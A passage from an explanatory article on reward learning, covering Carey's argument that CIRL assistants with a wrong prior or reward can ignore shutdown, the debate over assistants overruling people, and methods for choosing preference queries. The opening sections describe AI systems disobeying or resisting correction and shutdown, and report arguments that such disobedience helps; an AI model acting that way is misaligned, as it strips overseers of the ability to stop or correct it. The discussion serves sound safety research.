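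These examples use a faulty reward function with a correct prior. Carey states that, with a trivial modification, the examples would show a wrong prior causing the same problems, but doesn't work through a case. The calculation above supports this claim for disobedience. Earlier theorems by Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues assume that the system has the correct posterior, and Carey traces the failure to this assumption. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, rather than on an entire prior and reward function being right.

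One reply, in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, accepts that such errors are a real problem but points out that any method can fail if it is implemented badly. The post also concedes that some methods are more fragile than others, which is Carey's point. A shutdown button is meant for cases where other parts of the system have failed, so it should depend on as few of those parts as possible.

Researchers also disagree about whether an assistant should ever overrule the person. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether inferring her wishes from a shutdown is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues. If the posterior is correct, an assistant that sometimes disobeys serves her better than one that repeats her mistakes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions the opposite risk, that too much uncertainty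 about the reward makes a system perform poorly. In the calculation above, an assistant that overestimates h lets her stop too many good actions by mistake. If the true chance of harm is 0.1%, deferring loses 0.009 per action, which is small compared with the loss from ignoring a justified correction.

The AI also has to be uncertain about the right things. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. It could ask questions and update perfectly on the answers, but if every reward function in its prior favors paperclips, a request to stop making them would have no effect.

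*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates shutdown from the inference of values. It proves that no single reward function, maximized in the usual way, can satisfy all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment where the agent can be shut down, tamper with its rewards or cause a catastrophe. It instead proposes a ranked list of separate reward functions. The agent considers the reward for its task only after meeting the safety requirements that rank above it, so a wrong prior about the task can't outweigh an instruction to stop.

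### Choosing the next question

When the assistant can afford another question, it needs a way to score the possible ones. The most common score is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function, measured by entropy. For a comparison it equals

H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

where H(q) is the entropy of an event with probability q, and the averages run over the learner's current belief. A question scores well if the learner can't predict the answer, but each reward function it considers possible can.

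Volume removal scores a question by how much its answer is expected to shrink the unnormalized posterior. If the learner gave an answer probability Z, the unnormalized posterior after that answer sums to Z, so the answer removes a volume of 1 − Z. For a question whose two answers have predicted probabilities q and 1 − q, the expected removal is 2q(1 − q), which is largest at q = ½. Two identical options have q = ½, so comparing them gets the highest possible score even though the information gain is zero.

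Both scores treat all uncertainty about the reward as equally important. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object that many reward functions lead to the same behavior, so questions that distinguish between them are wasted. Their method lets the designer choose a measure of how similar two reward functions are in practice, such as whether they rank trajectories alike. The learner then picks the question after which two reward functions drawn from its posterior should be most similar on average, a rule that includes information gain as a special case.

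The tests of this method used tasks where the learner is trained in one setting and acts in another. In one, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and a different model of arm then used the learned reward. In another, the learner inferred views on writing quality from comments in a Reddit forum about pets, then applied them to a forum about philosophy. The behavior-based scores beat information gain in these tasks and in a synthetic one, by up to 85%. The answers came from simulated people whose choices matched their reward functions about 95% of the time, so it is less certain how well the method works with real people.

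Ellis and colleagues describe an earlier method by Nils Wilde and colleagues that selects two plausible reward functions for which each one's best trajectory would be a serious mistake if the other were right. The person then compares those two trajectories. This method requires finding the best trajectory for any given reward function, which can be slow.

It also matters who answers. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) assume each person's consistency is known and choose the person whose answer would leave the smallest expected error. They find that a less consistent person is often more informative, because occasional mistakes reveal how close two options are. They advise against using volume removal to choose whom to ask, since removing more volume doesn't always make the belief more accurate.

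All these scores average over the learner's current beliefs, so a wrong prior can keep the learner from asking the question that would correct it. Suppose a learner has normal priors with mean zero for the weights on honesty and kindness, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 respectively. Comparing replies that differ by one unit of honesty has an information gain of about 0.135 bits. The same comparison for kindness has a gain of about 0.0018 bits, roughly 75 times less, so the learner will delay asking about kindness even if the person cares a great deal about it. Avoiding this problem probably accounts for some of the improvement from Merker and colleagues' edited prior.

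A learner that looks only one question ahead can also stop too early. After the five answers about styles A and B, another such question would give the optimist an expected 0.066 bits of information and the pessimist 0.069. But one more answer would not change what either does. The optimist would still choose A after an answer for B, and the pessimist would need three more answers for A in a row to give up the safe option. Each therefore calculates that one more question would not improve its choice, even though the two disagree about what to do.

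### Wasserstein information criteria

In *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria*, Helin, Marzouk and Rojo-Garcia (2026) score an experiment by the expected Wasserstein distance between prior and posterior, which measures how far the learner's belief should move. They developed this criterion for problems such as reconstructing an image from indirect measurements, where information gain can favor extreme designs.

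The difference is easiest to see with normal distributions. If an experiment reduces the standard deviation of one unknown from s₀ to s₁, the information gain is ln(s₀ / s₁), which has no upper limit. The criterion based on W2 is 2s₀(s₀ − s₁), which cannot exceed 2s₀². Consider two weights with standard deviations of 1. One set of questions would reduce the first standard deviation to 0.01 and leave the second unchanged. Another set would reduce both to 0.2. The first set has the higher information gain (4.6 against 3.2), but the second set scores higher on the Wasserstein criterion (3.2 against 1.98).

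An answer to the question about A and B moves a Beta(a, b) belief by an expected W1 distance of 2ab / (s²(s + 1)), where s = a + b. After the five answers, this distance is 0.045 for the pessimist and 0.029 for the optimist, although their information gains are almost equal.

Helin and colleagues also prove that the W1 criterion is stable when the prior changes. If two priors are close, then

difference in score ≤ W1 between priors + K × W2 between priors

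where K is a constant that depends on the experiment. They know of no similar result for information gain. The theorem assumes measurements with normally distributed noise that isn't too small, and priors without heavy tails, so it doesn't cover comparisons as stated.

Their proof also yields a bound on the expected W1 between the two posteriors, averaged over possible data instead of computed for the data that arrived. Averaging makes a large difference, and a version for comparisons is easy to derive in total variation. Multiply the distance between the posteriors by the probability Z of the answers under the chosen prior, and the 1/Z in the stability bound disappears. Adding up over all possible series of answers gives

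average total variation between posteriors ≤ 2 × total variation between priors

for any number of answers. Before asking anything, a designer can therefore expect a small error in the prior to stay small. But the average uses the chosen prior's own predictions, so it gives almost no weight to answers that this prior considers improbable. An unexpected instruction to stop is one of those answers.

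Learners can also disagree even when the score is stable. Before any answers, the optimist and the pessimist give the question about A and B exactly the same W1 score, 0.053, but their beliefs are 0.6 apart.

### Asking where the learners disagree

A designer whose main worry is the choice of prior can score each possible question by how much the learners differ in the probabilities they give to each answer, then ask the question with the largest difference. This is a small version of query by committee, an established machine learning method that selects questions based on disagreement among several models.

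In the honesty and kindness example, suppose one learner's prior has a correlation of +0.99 between the two weights and the other's has −0.99, and earlier answers have fixed the honesty weight at 2. One learner is almost certain that the kindness weight is about 2, and the other that it is about −2. Each expects only about 0.0015 bits from a question about kindness, so neither would ask it. But one predicts that the person will choose the kinder reply 88% of the time, and the other predicts 12%. A designer who gives the two learners equal weight would expect about 0.47 bits from the question, because either answer would be about seven times as probable under one prior as under the other.

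If the learners predict the same answer to every question the designer can ask but still recommend different actions, the designer has to find a new kind of question or else use a rule for choosing an action under several priors.

The designer should first check whether resolving a disagreement between the learners could change what the system does, since they may differ greatly about a feature that no available action affects. Comparing the options that each learner ranks highest is a good place to start, as in Wilde and colleagues' method. The designer should also include priors that differ in more than one respect, because disagreement between two learners can't reveal a mistake they share. If both priors rule out the possibility that spilled coffee matters, the learners will agree on every question about spills.

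The email assistant would need at least six more answers to settle the choice between A and the safe option if A keeps winning 80% of the time. The wrong choice loses at most 0.2 per email by either learner's estimate, so six questions are too many for a single email. They are probably worthwhile if the assistant will write to her every day.
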